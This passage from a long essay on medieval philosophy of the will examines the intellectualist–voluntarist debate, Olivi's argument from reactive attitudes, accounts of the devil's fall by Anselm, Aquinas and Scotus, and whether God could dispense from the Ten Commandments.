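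Two other theologians sought a middle position. According to Hoffmann (2020), Giles of Rome held that the known object moves the will, but that the will controls which aspect of the object moves it. Someone tempted to fornicate, for example, can attend to the pleasure of the act or to what is wrong with it. John of Morrovalle held that the will moves itself, but that the known object first gives it an inclination. Godfrey rejected both theories. Giles's theory seems to raise the same difficulty again, since we can ask why the will turned to the pleasure.

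Godfrey and Henry also disagreed about moral education. Most people agreed that virtues are habits a person has to acquire. Henry put all the moral virtues in the will, because he thought the will does not naturally follow reason and needs training. Godfrey put them in the desires that come from the senses, because he thought the will already follows reason and only those desires can interfere.

### Olivi on anger, gratitude and trust

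Peter John Olivi (1248–1298), a Franciscan friar, argued from the way people treat one another that the will moves itself. *Peter of John Olivi's Case against Aquinas's Explanation of the Causes* (Whitehouse 2022) dates Olivi's long discussion of freedom to within a year of the condemnation.

Olivi's argument starts from seven pairs of attitudes, which Pasnau (2025) lists in translation in *Medieval Zeal and Modern Blame*: zeal and mercy, friendship and hostility, pride and shame, gratitude and ingratitude, obligation and freedom, trust and mistrust, and fear and recklessness. Zeal here means indignation at wrongdoing. If a dog steals someone's dinner, she may be annoyed, but she does not think the dog deserves indignation. If her neighbour steals it, she thinks he does, and she is indignant at him as well as at the theft. Olivi thought that her indignation depends on two beliefs, that the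 neighbour ought not to have stolen the dinner and that he could have avoided it. If he had no free power to hold back, the second belief is false and the indignation is misplaced. Olivi argued similarly about the other attitudes. Gratitude, for instance, is misplaced if the person who helped could not have failed to help.

Olivi considered whether all these attitudes might rest on a mistake. He rejected this idea because people become better by living according to them, and he thought people could not keep improving in every way by following a great falsehood. He said that without the freedom these attitudes require, human beings would be only "intellectual beasts".

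Olivi used the same concern about blame against Aquinas. Aquinas followed Aristotle in explaining how someone can act against what she knows. A woman may know that adultery is wrong but, because of strong desire, fail to see that what she is about to do is adultery. Olivi objected that she would then be blameless when she consents. Aquinas could blame her for letting her desire hide the truth, but Olivi thought this blamed her for the wrong thing. His objection is reasonable if she cannot see what she is doing. However, we often blame people for earlier choices, as when a drunk driver no longer has enough control to stop.

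Olivi's argument is weakest where it infers the truth of these attitudes from their value. A false belief can do a lot of good, since a patient may recover faster because she overestimates her chances. The twentieth-century philosopher Peter Strawson agreed with Olivi that we cannot give up attitudes like resentment and gratitude and would be worse off without them, but he denied that they need any theory of the will to justify them. Olivi could answer that we then cannot say why people deserve resentment and dogs do not. But an intellectualist can reply that people are able to understand a rebuke and change their minds because of it.

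### Why voluntarism won

According to Pasnau, within a few decades of Olivi's discussion almost no one in Europe seriously disputed that the human will stands outside the chain of natural causes, and this consensus lasted until the Reformation. He finds this puzzling because he thinks voluntarism is very hard to believe. The condemnation made it risky to argue against voluntarism at Paris, but Tempier had no authority over other universities, and the condemnation does not explain why he and his advisers cared about the will. Kent adds that in 1325 another bishop of Paris annulled every article that people had claimed touched Aquinas's work, but voluntarism stayed dominant.

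According to Pasnau, medieval philosophers needed voluntarism to justify how strongly they felt about right and wrong. Socrates and most ancient philosophers after him thought that people do wrong because they do not know what is good for them. In his defence speech, Socrates told the jurors that if he had done wrong, they should instruct him privately instead of punishing him. As late as the sixth century, Boethius wrote that wrongdoers deserve the sympathy we give to sick people. Medieval Christians increasingly saw a wrong act as contempt for God, which called for anger, and a good act as love of God, which called for joy. Such strong reactions make sense only if people are ultimately responsible for what they do, and voluntarists thought a self-moving will made people responsible in this way.

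Article 158 fits this explanation well. In it, Tempier banned the idea that the law should punish only to cure ignorance, which is close to what Socrates told the jurors, along with the claim that a person's conclusion about what to do takes away the freedom of the will. Olivi fits even better. But Tempier's stated objection to article 130 was about grace, and Henry's case for the will in 1276 was about the superiority of love to knowledge. Pasnau could count Henry's praise of love as the joyful side of medieval zeal, though Henry was comparing two powers of the soul, not discussing blame. So Pasnau has probably found one important reason for the success of voluntarism, though it explains Olivi better than Henry or Tempier.

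His other main witness is John Buridan, the most influential philosopher at Paris in the second quarter of the fourteenth century. Buridan set out the case that everything happens by necessity and admitted that "we have few arguments to refute this opinion" apart from those that rest on faith and morality. If causes outside us settled all our acts, he thought, nobody could deserve credit or blame for them. So he wrote that he wanted to believe, firmly and without conditions, that the will can do either of two opposite things when everything else is the same.

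Some scholars suspect that Buridan was secretly a determinist who wrote this to stay out of trouble. Pasnau takes him at his word, because Buridan also explained why he was willing to believe something he could not defend. He wrote that someone can raise a hundred questions even about a straw in front of your eyes, and the wisest scholars will disagree about the answers. He concluded that it would be foolish to leave the "common path" in religion or morals every time you meet an argument you cannot answer.

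This is sensible advice about clever arguments in general, but it would have supported determinism equally well if Buridan had lived among determinists, so it gives no evidence that the will is free. Beyond faith and common opinion, Buridan supported voluntarism only by appealing to experience and claiming that morality requires it. Pasnau rejects the claim about morality, arguing that people can be responsible for what they do even if causes determine their choices, and that we would have to give up only the harsher kinds of blame.

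### Is an undetermined will intelligible?

Suppose Anna finds a wallet and judges, all things considered, that she should return it. On the voluntarist account, she could return it or keep it, even if her thoughts, desires and character were the same either way. If she keeps it, nothing about her before the choice explains why she kept it rather than returning it, so her choice looks like an accident. In the comments on the History of Philosophy interview with Pink, Adamson says that intellectualists who think freedom is compatible with causal determination would accuse voluntarists of adding a "magic" step in which the will "just chooses".

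Voluntarists can answer part of this. Anna kept the wallet because she wanted the money, which was a reason even though she judged it the weaker one. The money also gives her will an object, which answers Godfrey's argument that a choice against judgement would be a choice of nothing. This doesn't explain why the weaker reason won. Aquinas accepted a similar gap in explaining God's choice of this world, since God had as good a reason to make a different one. Anna's case is harder to accept because she chooses the option that her judgement rejects, while God chooses among options that his wisdom approves. But a choice can lack a complete explanation without being contradictory, so the objection does not show that such a will is impossible.

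The objection weakens Olivi's argument more. His argument depends on Anna's freedom making it fitting to blame her. But if exactly the same Anna could have returned the wallet, it is hard to see what we learn about her from her keeping it, or why we should be angry with her rather than just sorry about how things turned out. Voluntarists reply that Anna herself causes the choice by her will, and that nothing else causes her to cause it. Olivi and Ockham both thought we know this power from experience. But experience is weak evidence for it, because a person who did not know what was causing her choices would also feel that nothing was.

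Anna's case is also difficult for intellectualists. As with the dieter and the cake, they have to say that her judgement failed before she acted. This may often be true, but they will say it about every such case, and it is hard to imagine a human choice that would prove them wrong. An angel makes a better test because it has no body and no passions to distract it.

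## How could an angel with perfect knowledge choose wrongly?

Medieval Christians believed that the devil had been a good angel until he freely turned against God. He is harder for an intellectualist to explain than any human wrongdoer, because the usual explanations of wrongdoing do not apply to him. Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2021), compares him with the wrongdoers Aristotle described, who are ignorant of the good in some way, act while passion clouds their thinking, or have acquired vices from a bad upbringing. Angels have no passions, and the devil had no bad habits because he had never done anything wrong before. Angels also understand things immediately, so he could not have made a mistake partway through an argument.

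His knowledge was not quite complete, however. Theologians took the story from the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, a twelfth-century textbook on which every future master of theology had to lecture. In Lombard's version, God made all the angels good, and they stayed that way for a short time. They were not unhappy, but they did not yet see God directly. Then each made a first free decision. Some turned to God, who made them unable to sin from then on, and the others turned away and could never come back. So the story is about a mind that is far better than ours and has nothing wrong with it, but does not know everything, as God does.

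Hoffmann says the theologians could know only from revelation that an angel had fallen, but could use philosophy to investigate whether such a fall was possible. He compares the case to the thought experiments of present-day philosophers, because it isolates the intellect and the will. Most of the medieval thinkers he examines did not allow for "clear-eyed evildoing", which means doing wrong while fully aware that it is wrong and will harm oneself.

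### Anselm's angel

Augustine had said that the good angels persevered because God gave them the grace to do so, and that the others fell because they lacked it. This seems to make the fall God's fault. In *De casu diaboli* (*On the Fall of the Devil*), a dialogue between a teacher and a student, Anselm of Canterbury (c. 1033–1109) answers that God offered perseverance to all the angels. In *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, Wood (2016) compares this to John offering Tom a horse. If Tom refuses it, John has not given him a horse, but only because Tom would not take it.

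The devil refused because he preferred something else. To explain how he could, Anselm imagines God making an angel in stages.

1. God gives the angel the power to will but no inclination towards anything. The angel wills nothing, because nothing gets him started.
2. God adds the affection for advantage, an inclination towards the angel's own happiness. The angel now wants whatever he thinks will make him happy. He wants the greatest advantages if he can have them and lesser ones if he cannot, down to the pleasures of animals. He is not just, because he would want these things whether or not it was right to. But he is not unjust either, because he has no power to want anything else.
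3. Suppose God had given him only the affection for justice, an inclination towards what is right. He would then will only what is right, but he could not help it, so he would again be neither just nor unjust.
4. God gives him both. He can now want happiness within the limits of justice, or want it regardless of them. Whether he is just is finally up to him.

Williams, in *Be anxious for nothing*, admits that he cannot imagine how an angel without a body would enjoy animal pleasures. The stage still matters to the argument because the angel in it can be extremely intelligent, rank every advantage correctly and work out how to get each one, yet have no moral character.

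Williams reads Anselm as treating justice and advantage as two kinds of good, neither of which reduces to the other. Scholars dispute this, and some think that Anselm's angels want everything for the sake of happiness, with justice only limiting how they pursue it. Williams's reading makes it easier to see how a good intellect could go with a bad will, because an angel could see that an act was unjust and also see, correctly, that it would benefit him. Anselm also doesn't think that a bad will is weaker or less real than a good one. He says that a greedy will is as much something as a generous will, and that only the injustice in it is a lack.

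Anselm does not say what the devil wanted, but it was something good that he did not yet have. God meant him to have it later, since the good angels afterwards received it as a reward. The devil was like an heir who knows that a house will be hers next year and moves in today. She is right that the house is good, and she has no special liking for trespass.

The devil also did not know that God would punish him. Anselm argues that the angels knew they would deserve punishment if they sinned, but had good reasons to think God would not punish them. As far as they could tell, God had never punished anyone, he was unlikely to condemn a creature he had made good, and he had already decided how many would enjoy his company for ever, so losing an angel would spoil his plan. (They did not know that God was going to create human beings, who could take the empty places.) Anselm's argument needs this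 ignorance because, if the devil had been certain that disobedience would make him miserable, his wish for happiness would have kept him obedient and he would have had no real choice.

The devil already knew what was right. Knowing about the punishment would have prevented his fall, but that was knowledge of what was good for him, and it would not have made him just.

The student finally asks why the devil willed what he should not have willed. Anselm answers that he did so only because he willed it, and that nothing else drove or attracted his will.

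### Did the choice make sense?

Many of Anselm's modern readers have stopped there, but Wood thinks they have solved only one of two problems. He calls the first the hard problem. If the devil's desires determined his choice, God is responsible, since God gave him those desires. If they did not, the choice looks like an accident that happened to him. Anselm's two affections are meant to help with this. Neither determines what the devil does, but both are his own, so whichever he follows, the choice expresses something in him.

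Wood calls the harder problem that of explaining why the choice would make sense to the devil himself. Suppose someone can have either a fortune or a nice piece of cake, and takes the cake. Saying that she was free to take it, or that she wanted it, explains very little, because she presumably wanted the fortune much more. Obeying God should have looked at least as attractive to an unfallen angel as the fortune looks to us.

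Wood's solution comes from the economics of consumer choice. A shopper with a fixed sum to spend on burgers and hot dogs likes both, but prefers one to the other by some amount. An economist expects her to buy the affordable mixture that satisfies her most. If burgers become cheaper, she buys a different mixture, although her tastes haven't changed.

Wood treats an angel as a shopper whose money is something like attention or effort. He can spend it on the gift of perseverance or on the forbidden good, and he wants both. Wood shows this with curves, but invented figures can also illustrate it. Suppose that an angel has 30 units of attention and that each unit of either good takes one unit of attention. Let his satisfaction be √*P* + √(*F*/2), where *P* is the amount of perseverance and *F* the amount of the forbidden good, so that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the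 one before, and perseverance counts for more than the forbidden good. His satisfaction is greatest with 20 units of perseverance and 10 of the forbidden good.

God now tells the angels to take less of the forbidden good than they could. In Wood's model, this amounts to asking them to act as if each unit of it took more attention, say two units instead of one. An angel who obeys and chooses the best combination on those terms has 24 units of perseverance and 3 of the forbidden good.

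| What the angel does | Perseverance | Forbidden good | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command | 20 | 10 | 6.71 |
| Obeys the command | 24 | 3 | 6.12 |
| Takes more of the forbidden good than of perseverance | 14 | 16 | 6.57 |
| Takes only the forbidden good | 0 | 30 | 3.87 |

The actual price has not changed, so nothing stops the devil from ignoring the command. If he does not expect punishment, ignoring it leaves him better off by his own standards, at 6.71 instead of 6.12. God gave him his desires, and there is nothing wrong with them. He sins only because he continues to satisfy them after God has told him not to.

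This is a rather small sin for the devil, so Wood adds two later stages. In the first, the devil is pleased to have got away with it and dwells on the forbidden good until he wants it more than perseverance. In the second, his desire keeps strengthening itself, as an addict's does, until he sees no value in perseverance at all. By then the last row of the table, once the worst of the four for him, has become the best.

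Barnwell (2017), in *The 'harder problem' of the devil's fall is still a problem*, makes four objections.

His first is that angels cannot really mix the two goods, since they either take the forbidden good or they don't. Wood anticipated this and suggested that an angel chooses the forbidden good outright when he takes more of it than of perseverance. But Wood's devil falls while he still has more of perseverance than of the forbidden good, as in the first row of the table, so by Wood's own test he has fallen without choosing the forbidden good.

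Barnwell's second objection is that the account makes God look like a tyrant, which Wood had wanted to avoid. The devil earns eternal punishment by staying exactly where God had put him. His later slide into depravity does not resolve the objection. If the slide was inevitable, the whole punishment is ultimately for the small first step. If it was not, the devil might have stopped after that step, and then either God would have damned him for a trifle or he would not really have fallen.

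These two objections are fair, but Wood could answer much of them by dropping his test for an outright choice. People often disobey by degrees, and a small act of disobedience can be serious because of whom it defies.

The third objection is stronger. If it is rational to prefer 6.71 to 6.12, the good angels were irrational. Wood suggests that they may have expected God to punish disobedience or reward obedience. Barnwell's fourth objection is that we then have to explain why the devil did not expect the same, since all the angels had the same evidence. If God gave the good ones better judgement, he is responsible for the difference between them, and if he did not, the devil was unlucky, so the hard problem remains. Barnwell concludes that there was only ever one problem, which is what finally tipped the devil towards sin. We can call it a mystery, blame God to some extent, or decide that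 the story isn't true.

Anselm offers a better defence of the good angels than the one Wood gives. If justice is a separate kind of good, as Williams thinks, they had a reason to obey that did not depend on how much satisfaction it would bring. Giving up some happiness because it would be wrong to take it is not like giving up a fortune for a piece of cake. But the devil had this reason too. We can understand his choice by one standard and the good angels' by another, and there seems to be no third standard for choosing between them. So we can say what each angel saw in his choice, but not why he chose it over the other.

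### Aquinas on wanting a good thing in the wrong way

This question is difficult for Aquinas because he held that the will wants only what the intellect presents as good. In *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, a question of the *Summa theologiae*, he states the difficulty as an objection. People sin by wanting something that seems good but isn't. But an angel who has not yet sinned makes no mistakes, so whatever seems good to him is good. He can therefore want only what is truly good, which is not a sin.

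Aquinas replies that there are two ways to sin. One is to choose something bad, like the adultery in Olivi's objection. This always involves ignorance or error, which comes from passion or habit, so an angel cannot sin this way. The other is to choose something good without keeping to the rule that governs it, as when someone prays but pays no attention to the order the Church has laid down for prayer. This person need not believe anything false; he has only failed to consider something he should have. The devil sinned this way, by seeking his own good without regard to the rule of God's will.

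The good in question was happiness. Aquinas denies that the devil wanted to be God's equal, because the devil knew that this was impossible. Becoming God's equal would also have meant becoming a different kind of thing and so ceasing to exist, and for the same reason, Aquinas says, a donkey does not want to be a horse. The devil wanted to reach final happiness by his own power, but only God is happy by his own power, and creatures have to receive such happiness as a gift. The devil may have settled for the happiness his own nature could give him, or he may have wanted the greater happiness God was offering, but without God's help. Aquinas notes that the second version agrees with Anselm.

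Aquinas also explains why no creature is by nature unable to sin. If a craftsman's hand were the standard for correct engraving, he could not engrave badly. God's will is like such a hand, because it has no higher purpose to serve. Every other will is right only when it follows a rule outside itself, as a soldier's will should follow his commander's. Any creature that cannot sin owes this to grace. So Aquinas, the model intellectualist, does not believe that a superior intellect guarantees a good will in creatures. He believes that God's will cannot go wrong, but in this passage he explains this by God's having no superior, without mentioning God's greater intellect.

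Aquinas also denies that the devil was badly made. He argues that a mind is naturally inclined towards good in general, so no demon is evil by nature. The devil could not have sinned in the first instant of his existence, because what a thing does as soon as it exists comes from whoever made it, as a limp comes from a leg that was defective at birth, and God does not cause sin. The devil therefore willed well at first, and his intellect was just as excellent when he later willed badly.

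### Is a failure to consider a failure of intellect?

Hoffmann classes inattention, error and ignorance as kinds of deficient cognition, and counts Aquinas among those who think that an evil will always presupposes one of them. The obvious argument for this is that thinking is what the intellect does, and something relevant was missing from the devil's thoughts when he made his choice.

In his disputed questions *On Evil*, however, Aquinas makes the gap look much less like a fault of the intellect. A carpenter needs a ruler to cut wood straight. He doesn't have to hold it all the time, but he is at fault if he starts to cut without it. Likewise, nobody has to be always thinking of the moral rule, and the fault begins when someone chooses without considering it. Aquinas says that the freedom of the will is enough to explain why that person did not consider it.

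On this account, the devil's non-consideration was a defect in how he used his intellect, not in the quality of the intellect itself. The carpenter already owns a perfectly accurate ruler, so a better one would not have helped him. Likewise, a more intelligent angel would have been no less likely to sin unless he was also more disposed to consider the rule. The longer version of the masters' proposition at Paris, according to which every bad will involves at least "some lack of knowledge", would have to be read loosely to cover this case, because the devil lacked no knowledge that he needed.

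But if freedom of the will explains why the devil did not look, then the defect in his thinking depends on his will, and Aquinas has conceded a good part of the voluntarists' position. Aquinas could avoid this by saying that the intellect failed on its own, but then the failure would be either bad luck or a flaw that God had put there. Hoffmann finds that all the thinkers he studies accept, at least implicitly, that a free choice can't be completely traced to what the chooser was thinking. Aquinas still differs from the voluntarists in one important way, since his devil never thinks "this is against God's rule" and does it anyway.

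It is also hard to believe that an angel would overlook such a thing. The philosopher Scott MacDonald has defended a similar explanation of the first sin. He gives the example of a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he doesn't think of his promise to take his children to the park. Wood replies that this is believable only when little is at stake. If a museum visitor tried to steal the *Mona Lisa*, we would not accept that he simply didn't think about the guards or about stealing being wrong.

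Aquinas has a partial answer. His devil is less like the thief than like the man who prays in the wrong way, since the devil could have had happiness and the rule concerned only how he should get it. But the man with the coffee forgets because human beings can keep only a few things in mind, whereas angels, according to Aquinas, do not have to compare things or reason step by step. Aquinas did think that an angel need not actively consider everything he knows, so an angel could overlook the rule. It still seems unlikely that the one thing he overlooked would be the one that mattered most.

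The account gives Aquinas a clear difference between angels and God. God always considers everything he knows, and there is no rule outside him that he could neglect.

### Scotus and the power to hold back

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris, explained the devil's fall without assuming that the devil had overlooked anything. In the second book of his *Ordinatio*, the revised version of his lectures on Lombard, he begins with Anselm's imaginary angel who has only the affection for advantage. Scotus gives this angel a full intellect. The angel would understand what happiness is and would want it as much as he could, just as an animal wants whatever it senses as pleasant. He could not hold back, so nobody could blame him for wanting too much.

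Scotus's imaginary angel is a serious challenge to Aquinas, who had defined the will as a rational appetite. The angel has such an appetite, because he wants what his intellect presents as good, but he is no freer than a hungry dog. Olivi had said that people without free will would be only intellectual beasts, and the angel is in effect such a beast.

The angel lacks the affection for justice. Scotus thinks of the two affections as the same will considered in two ways, not as separate parts of it. As an appetite that follows the intellect, the will inclines towards its own advantage, but as a free power it can restrain that inclination and love things for what they are in themselves. Because it can restrain itself, it ought to do so as far as justice requires.

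According to Scotus, the devil failed to moderate his desire for happiness. Scotus says someone can want happiness too intensely, for himself more than for God's sake, sooner than God intends, or without earning it. An heir who moves into a house early may be fully aware, as she does so, of the date on which it becomes hers, but on Aquinas's account she must somehow have stopped considering that date.

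According to Scotus, the devil's sin began with excessive self-love, which led him to crave happiness for himself and then to hate God for standing in the way. Scotus thought the craving was closer to lust than to pride because it was a craving for delight. Unlike Aquinas, he thought the devil could have wanted to be God's equal. People can wish for things they know to be impossible, such as never having been born, even though nobody sets out to do them, and an angel could wish for equality with God in the same way.

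Scotus took the two affections from Anselm but changed what they do. Anselm's devil abandoned justice and could not get it back. He kept only the obligation to have it and what Anselm calls "beautiful traces" of it. For Scotus, the affection for justice belongs to the will because the will is free, so the devil must still have it. This makes it easier to blame him for what he has done since, but harder to explain why, as everyone agreed, he would never repent. Hoffmann reports that many voluntarists denied that anything within the demons prevented them from changing their minds. Some went uncomfortably far in giving God an active role in keeping the demons' wills evil.

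Scotus can explain no better than Anselm why one angel held back and another did not. Like other voluntarists, he would answer that the will itself is the cause. For anyone who finds that unsatisfying, Aquinas at least identifies something that went wrong before the choice, even if the will turns out to have caused that too. But Scotus's account of the devil is more believable. We all know people who did wrong while seeing exactly what they were doing, and it is easier to imagine an angel ignoring a rule than failing to notice it.

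On Scotus's account, an angel with a better intellect would see more clearly what he could gain and where he ought to stop, but seeing this would not make him stop. The limit came from a higher will, because God had decided when and how the angels were to be happy.

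## Could God suspend the commandments? Duns Scotus

In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham takes up the knife before an angel stops him. In Exodus, God tells the Israelites to ask the Egyptians for silver and gold, which they carry away when they leave. God later tells the prophet Hosea to marry a prostitute. *Duns Scotus Decalogue or Trilogue* (2011) lists these as the most common cases in medieval debates about the Ten Commandments, which forbid killing, theft and adultery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Jacob, who had two wives, and the midwives God rewarded after they lied to Pharaoh.

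Medieval theologians usually counted the commandments as natural law, meaning moral principles that reason can know without revelation. They also believed that God never commands anything wrong, so Abraham must have been right to obey the command to kill Isaac. But if God's command was enough to make killing Isaac right, God's will seems to settle at least part of what is right. Aquinas and Scotus agreed that Abraham had done nothing wrong, but disagreed about whether God had suspended the commandment against killing.

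### Aquinas on killing and murder

Aquinas, in *Can dispensations be granted from the precepts of the Decalogue*, argues that not even God can suspend any of the Ten Commandments. A dispensation is permission not to follow a law in a particular case, and it makes sense when following the letter of the law would defeat the lawmaker's purpose. A besieged city might order certain men to take turns on guard, then excuse some who are needed more elsewhere. It could not sensibly excuse anyone from a law against betraying the city to the enemy, because that law states the purpose the guard duty serves. Aquinas thinks the commandments are like the law against betrayal. Some direct people towards God, and the others require people to give everyone their due and do nothing undue to anyone. If God suspended them, he would be giving up justice, and since God is justice itself, he would be denying himself.

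On this reading, the commandment against killing forbids only undue killing. An executioner does not break it, because the criminal's death is due. God is lord of life and death, and he imposes death on everyone, just and unjust, because of the sin of the first human beings. By commanding Isaac's death he made it due, so Abraham agreed to a killing that was not murder. Aquinas treats the other cases the same way in *Can the law of nature be changed*. Theft is taking something against its owner's will, and God owns the universe, so the Israelites were not stealing. God also instituted marriage, so Hosea did not commit adultery with a woman God had given him.

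Similarly, a lender who cancels a loan lets the borrower keep the money without suspending the rule that people must pay what they owe.

Aquinas also says that whatever God commands in human affairs is just by that fact, which sounds like theological voluntarism. Philip Quinn took the biblical cases to show that, for Aquinas, some acts are right or wrong because of what God commands. That is true, but a lender who forgives a debt also makes it right for the borrower to keep the money, and does so without creating morality. God's command changes what is due to Isaac, while the principle that people should get what is due to them comes from God's wisdom and stays the same.

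This answer brings the commandment close to "do not kill anyone you should not kill", which obviously has no exceptions. Aquinas can reply that it still rules out a lot for us, because we cannot make an innocent person's death due. But it hardly restricts God, who has the same claim on every life and so could order any number of killings without making an exception to the commandment. The explanation also works less well for lying, since a liar takes nothing that God could claim to own. Aquinas held elsewhere in the *Summa* that lying is always wrong, and that God rewarded the midwives for fearing him and not for their lie.

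### Scotus on killing and natural law

Scotus took up the question in the third book of his *Ordinatio* (distinction 37), where he asks whether all ten commandments belong to the natural law. He thought that answers like Aquinas's explained the biblical texts away. He considers two killings that are alike in every circumstance, except that God has forbidden only one. If God could make the forbidden killing wrong and the other permissible, Scotus says, then he can suspend the commandment outright, and he did so for Abraham.

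Aquinas could answer that the killings differ in another way, because only one of the victims is due to die. But on his account God's command made Isaac's death due, so he and Scotus are so far describing the same event in different words. They disagree about why God could give such a command. Aquinas appeals to God's rights over human life, while Scotus denies that the commandment was ever a necessary truth.

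According to Scotus, the natural law in the strict sense contains only practical principles that are evident to anyone who understands their terms, and whatever follows from them. God cannot make them false, just as he cannot make a part greater than the whole. One such principle is that if God exists, people must love him as God. He is by definition the best thing there is, so nobody may worship anything else as God or treat him with contempt. The commandments against having other gods and against misusing God's name follow from this.

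The commandment to keep the Sabbath is harder to classify. In a passage translated in *Scotus on Sabbath* (2007), Scotus says that the choice of one time over another is not strictly natural law. Christians had moved their day of worship from Saturday to Sunday. He also doubts whether reason requires worship at any definite time. Williams concludes that, on this analysis, only prohibitions, such as the rule against hating God, are strictly natural law.

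The other seven commandments concern parents, neighbours and their property. According to Alexander Broadie's Gifford Lecture *The Primacy of the Will*, Scotus excludes them from the strict natural law because a person could disobey them and still reach the ultimate end, happiness with God. Scotus still counts them as natural law in a looser sense, because they are "very consonant" with the necessary principles.

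He explains this kind of fit with the example of private property. A community ought to be peaceful, and private property helps a great deal. But people could also live in peace while holding everything in common, so peace does not strictly require private property. Scotus also thought that God could let men have more than one wife if a disaster threatened the survival of the human race.

The property example explains what Scotus means by "consonant", but it does not show that God could permit theft. If nobody owned anything, nobody could steal, so the commandment would have nothing to apply to, but it would not be false. Aquinas agreed that human reason had introduced private property because it was useful, and he still thought theft was always wrong. And the Egyptians did own their silver. Scotus therefore needed another argument to show, without relying on God's ownership of everything,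 that God could let the Israelites take it. He based that argument on God's freedom.

### The power to do otherwise

Scotus divides active powers into natures and wills. A nature always acts the same way in the same circumstances unless something stops it. A hot oven roasts meat and dries clay, and it cannot do anything else with them. A will can do either of two opposite things in the same circumstances. The intellect counts as a nature because it cannot help accepting what it clearly sees to be true.

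Scotus thought a decision could not be free if the will had this power only beforehand. Suppose Anna finds a wallet and decides at noon to return it. Suppose also, as may seem obvious, that she can decide either to return it or to keep it only until then. At eleven she has this power, but she has not yet made a decision that could be free. At noon she makes her decision, but she can no longer decide otherwise, so the decision is not free.

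Scotus concluded that at noon, while Anna is deciding to return the wallet, she must have the power to decide to keep it. She cannot decide on both, but her power to decide is prior to her decision as a cause is prior to its effect, even when the two occur at the same time. Scotus describes this by dividing a single moment into "instants of nature". In one, the will can choose either option, and in the next, it settles on one. Williams contrasts this with Aquinas, who seems to think that people have options because they can come to see different things as good over time.

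This matters even more for God than for Anna. On the usual medieval view, God is eternal and never changes his mind, so there was never a time when he was undecided. If freedom required such a time, God could never have been free.

Scotus therefore finds an order within God's one eternal choice. God's intellect first understands everything possible and everything necessarily true. It also understands contingent propositions, which could be either true or false, but does not yet judge which they are. Scotus compares this to considering whether the number of the stars is even. God's will then chooses whether each proposition is true or false, and God's intellect knows it as such.

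As Williams reads him, Scotus treats the moral law in exactly the same way as the existence of creatures. There are elephants and no unicorns because God willed it so. People have an obligation to honour their parents, and no similar obligation to their cousins, for the same reason. God may have had reasons for choosing one law over another, but nothing other than his will completely explains the choice. If something else did, Scotus thought, the law would be necessary.

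Scotus argues, roughly, that God's intellect cannot first work out the moral law and then present it to his will, because this would take away God's freedom.

1. Suppose that it is wrong for people to kill one another, whatever God wills.
2. God's intellect then sees that this is true before his will has chosen anything.
3. If God's will could reject this truth, God could have a bad will, which is impossible.
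4. So God's will has to accept it, and God necessarily wills something about creatures.
5. But God necessarily wills only himself. He wills everything else contingently.
6. So it is not wrong for people to kill one another whatever God wills. The prohibition depends on his will.

Aquinas could agree that God did not have to will creatures and still resist the conclusion, because he thought that if God makes human beings, he must treat them as their nature demands. Scotus himself accepts that if God makes creatures who can love, he cannot make it right for them to hate him. So Scotus cannot object to every necessity that applies only if God creates something, and he has to explain why duties to a neighbour are different. He could say that God has to love himself but does not have to love a neighbour, who is a finite good. But this assumes that God could make a neighbour and owe her nothing,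 which Aquinas denied.

Scotus's account of God's love for himself raises another problem for the argument from freedom. In a late disputation, he held that God loves himself both necessarily and freely, because God's will does this of itself and nothing else makes it do so. If necessity and freedom are compatible here, a perfect will might also accept the truth about killing both necessarily and freely. The argument therefore seems to prove less than Scotus wanted. It does show how closely the two questions of this dispute can be connected, since Scotus starts from the claim that knowledge cannot compel God's will and ends with the claim that God's will settles most of the moral law.

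### What could God not command?

God cannot do anything contradictory, so he cannot both forbid and permit the same act in the same respect. He also cannot command anything incompatible with his necessary love for himself, such as hatred of God, although Ockham later questioned this limit.

God seems to be free to change almost every other law. Elsewhere in the *Ordinatio* (book I, distinction 44), Scotus appears to say that laws about how people treat one another are right because God has made them laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system of law could, without contradiction, sometimes permit people to torture the innocent, tell lies or take other people's property. God does not act wrongly when he uses his absolute power to act outside a law he has made, because he can establish another law that is also right.

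In his Paris lectures, Scotus says that whatever God wills is right because God wills it, so God's justice does not rule out even the worst of these systems. Aquinas thought that God owes it to himself to give creatures what their natures require. Scotus thought that God's only strict obligation is to love his own goodness, and that he gives creatures what they need out of generosity. If God had given us commandments that were worse for us, we would have had less to thank him for, but he would not have been unjust.

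### How much of a voluntarist was Scotus?

Modern scholars disagree about whether Scotus meant all this literally. In *The Unmitigated Scotus* (1998) and several other articles, Williams argues that he did. On Williams's reading, the goodness of almost all things and the rightness of almost all acts depend wholly on God's will, and neither God's intellect nor human nature explains what he wills. The *Ordinatio*'s distinctions on the commandments and on God's power support this reading, as do the Paris lectures on justice. In the 2004 version of his Stanford entry, Williams adds that Scotus separated morality from happiness. On this view, God could have given beings exactly like us different commands, because the acts he commands are not necessary for our happiness and the acts he forbids are compatible with it.

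Allan Wolter, who translated much of Scotus into English, replied that Williams leaves out divine justice and what Scotus calls essential goodness, which a thing has by being what it is. Readers who think Scotus bases morality on the natures of things can also cite the eighteenth of his *Quodlibetal Questions*. There Scotus says that an act is morally good if it suits the person who does it, has an appropriate object and takes place in appropriate circumstances, provided that the person correctly judges all this and acts on that judgement. To judge whether an act is appropriate, she needs to know only her own nature and the natures of the act and the power she uses to do it. For example, she could see that feeding a hungry child is good without asking whether God had commanded it.

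This would make God's dispensations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "little more than a formality", since an act could become right only if the circumstances changed. Polygamy after a disaster fits this account, because it would then be reasonable for men to have more than one wife, and God would be confirming what reason already suggested. The case of Abraham does not fit, because Scotus imagines two killings in the same circumstances and says that God can make one wrong and the other permissible. God could not do this if the natures of the people and of the act determined whether the killing was wrong.

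Ingham (2001) also disputes Williams's reading in *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself*. Williams had accused other scholars of trying to save Scotus from a position they found unpalatable. In his questions on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which Ingham has written about elsewhere, Scotus calls the will a rational power because it can do opposite things, and he surprisingly classes the intellect with the powers that act by nature. The passage seems to support Ingham, since a rational power should not choose at random, but it does not show that God's reasons determine what he commands, or even that he always has strong ones.

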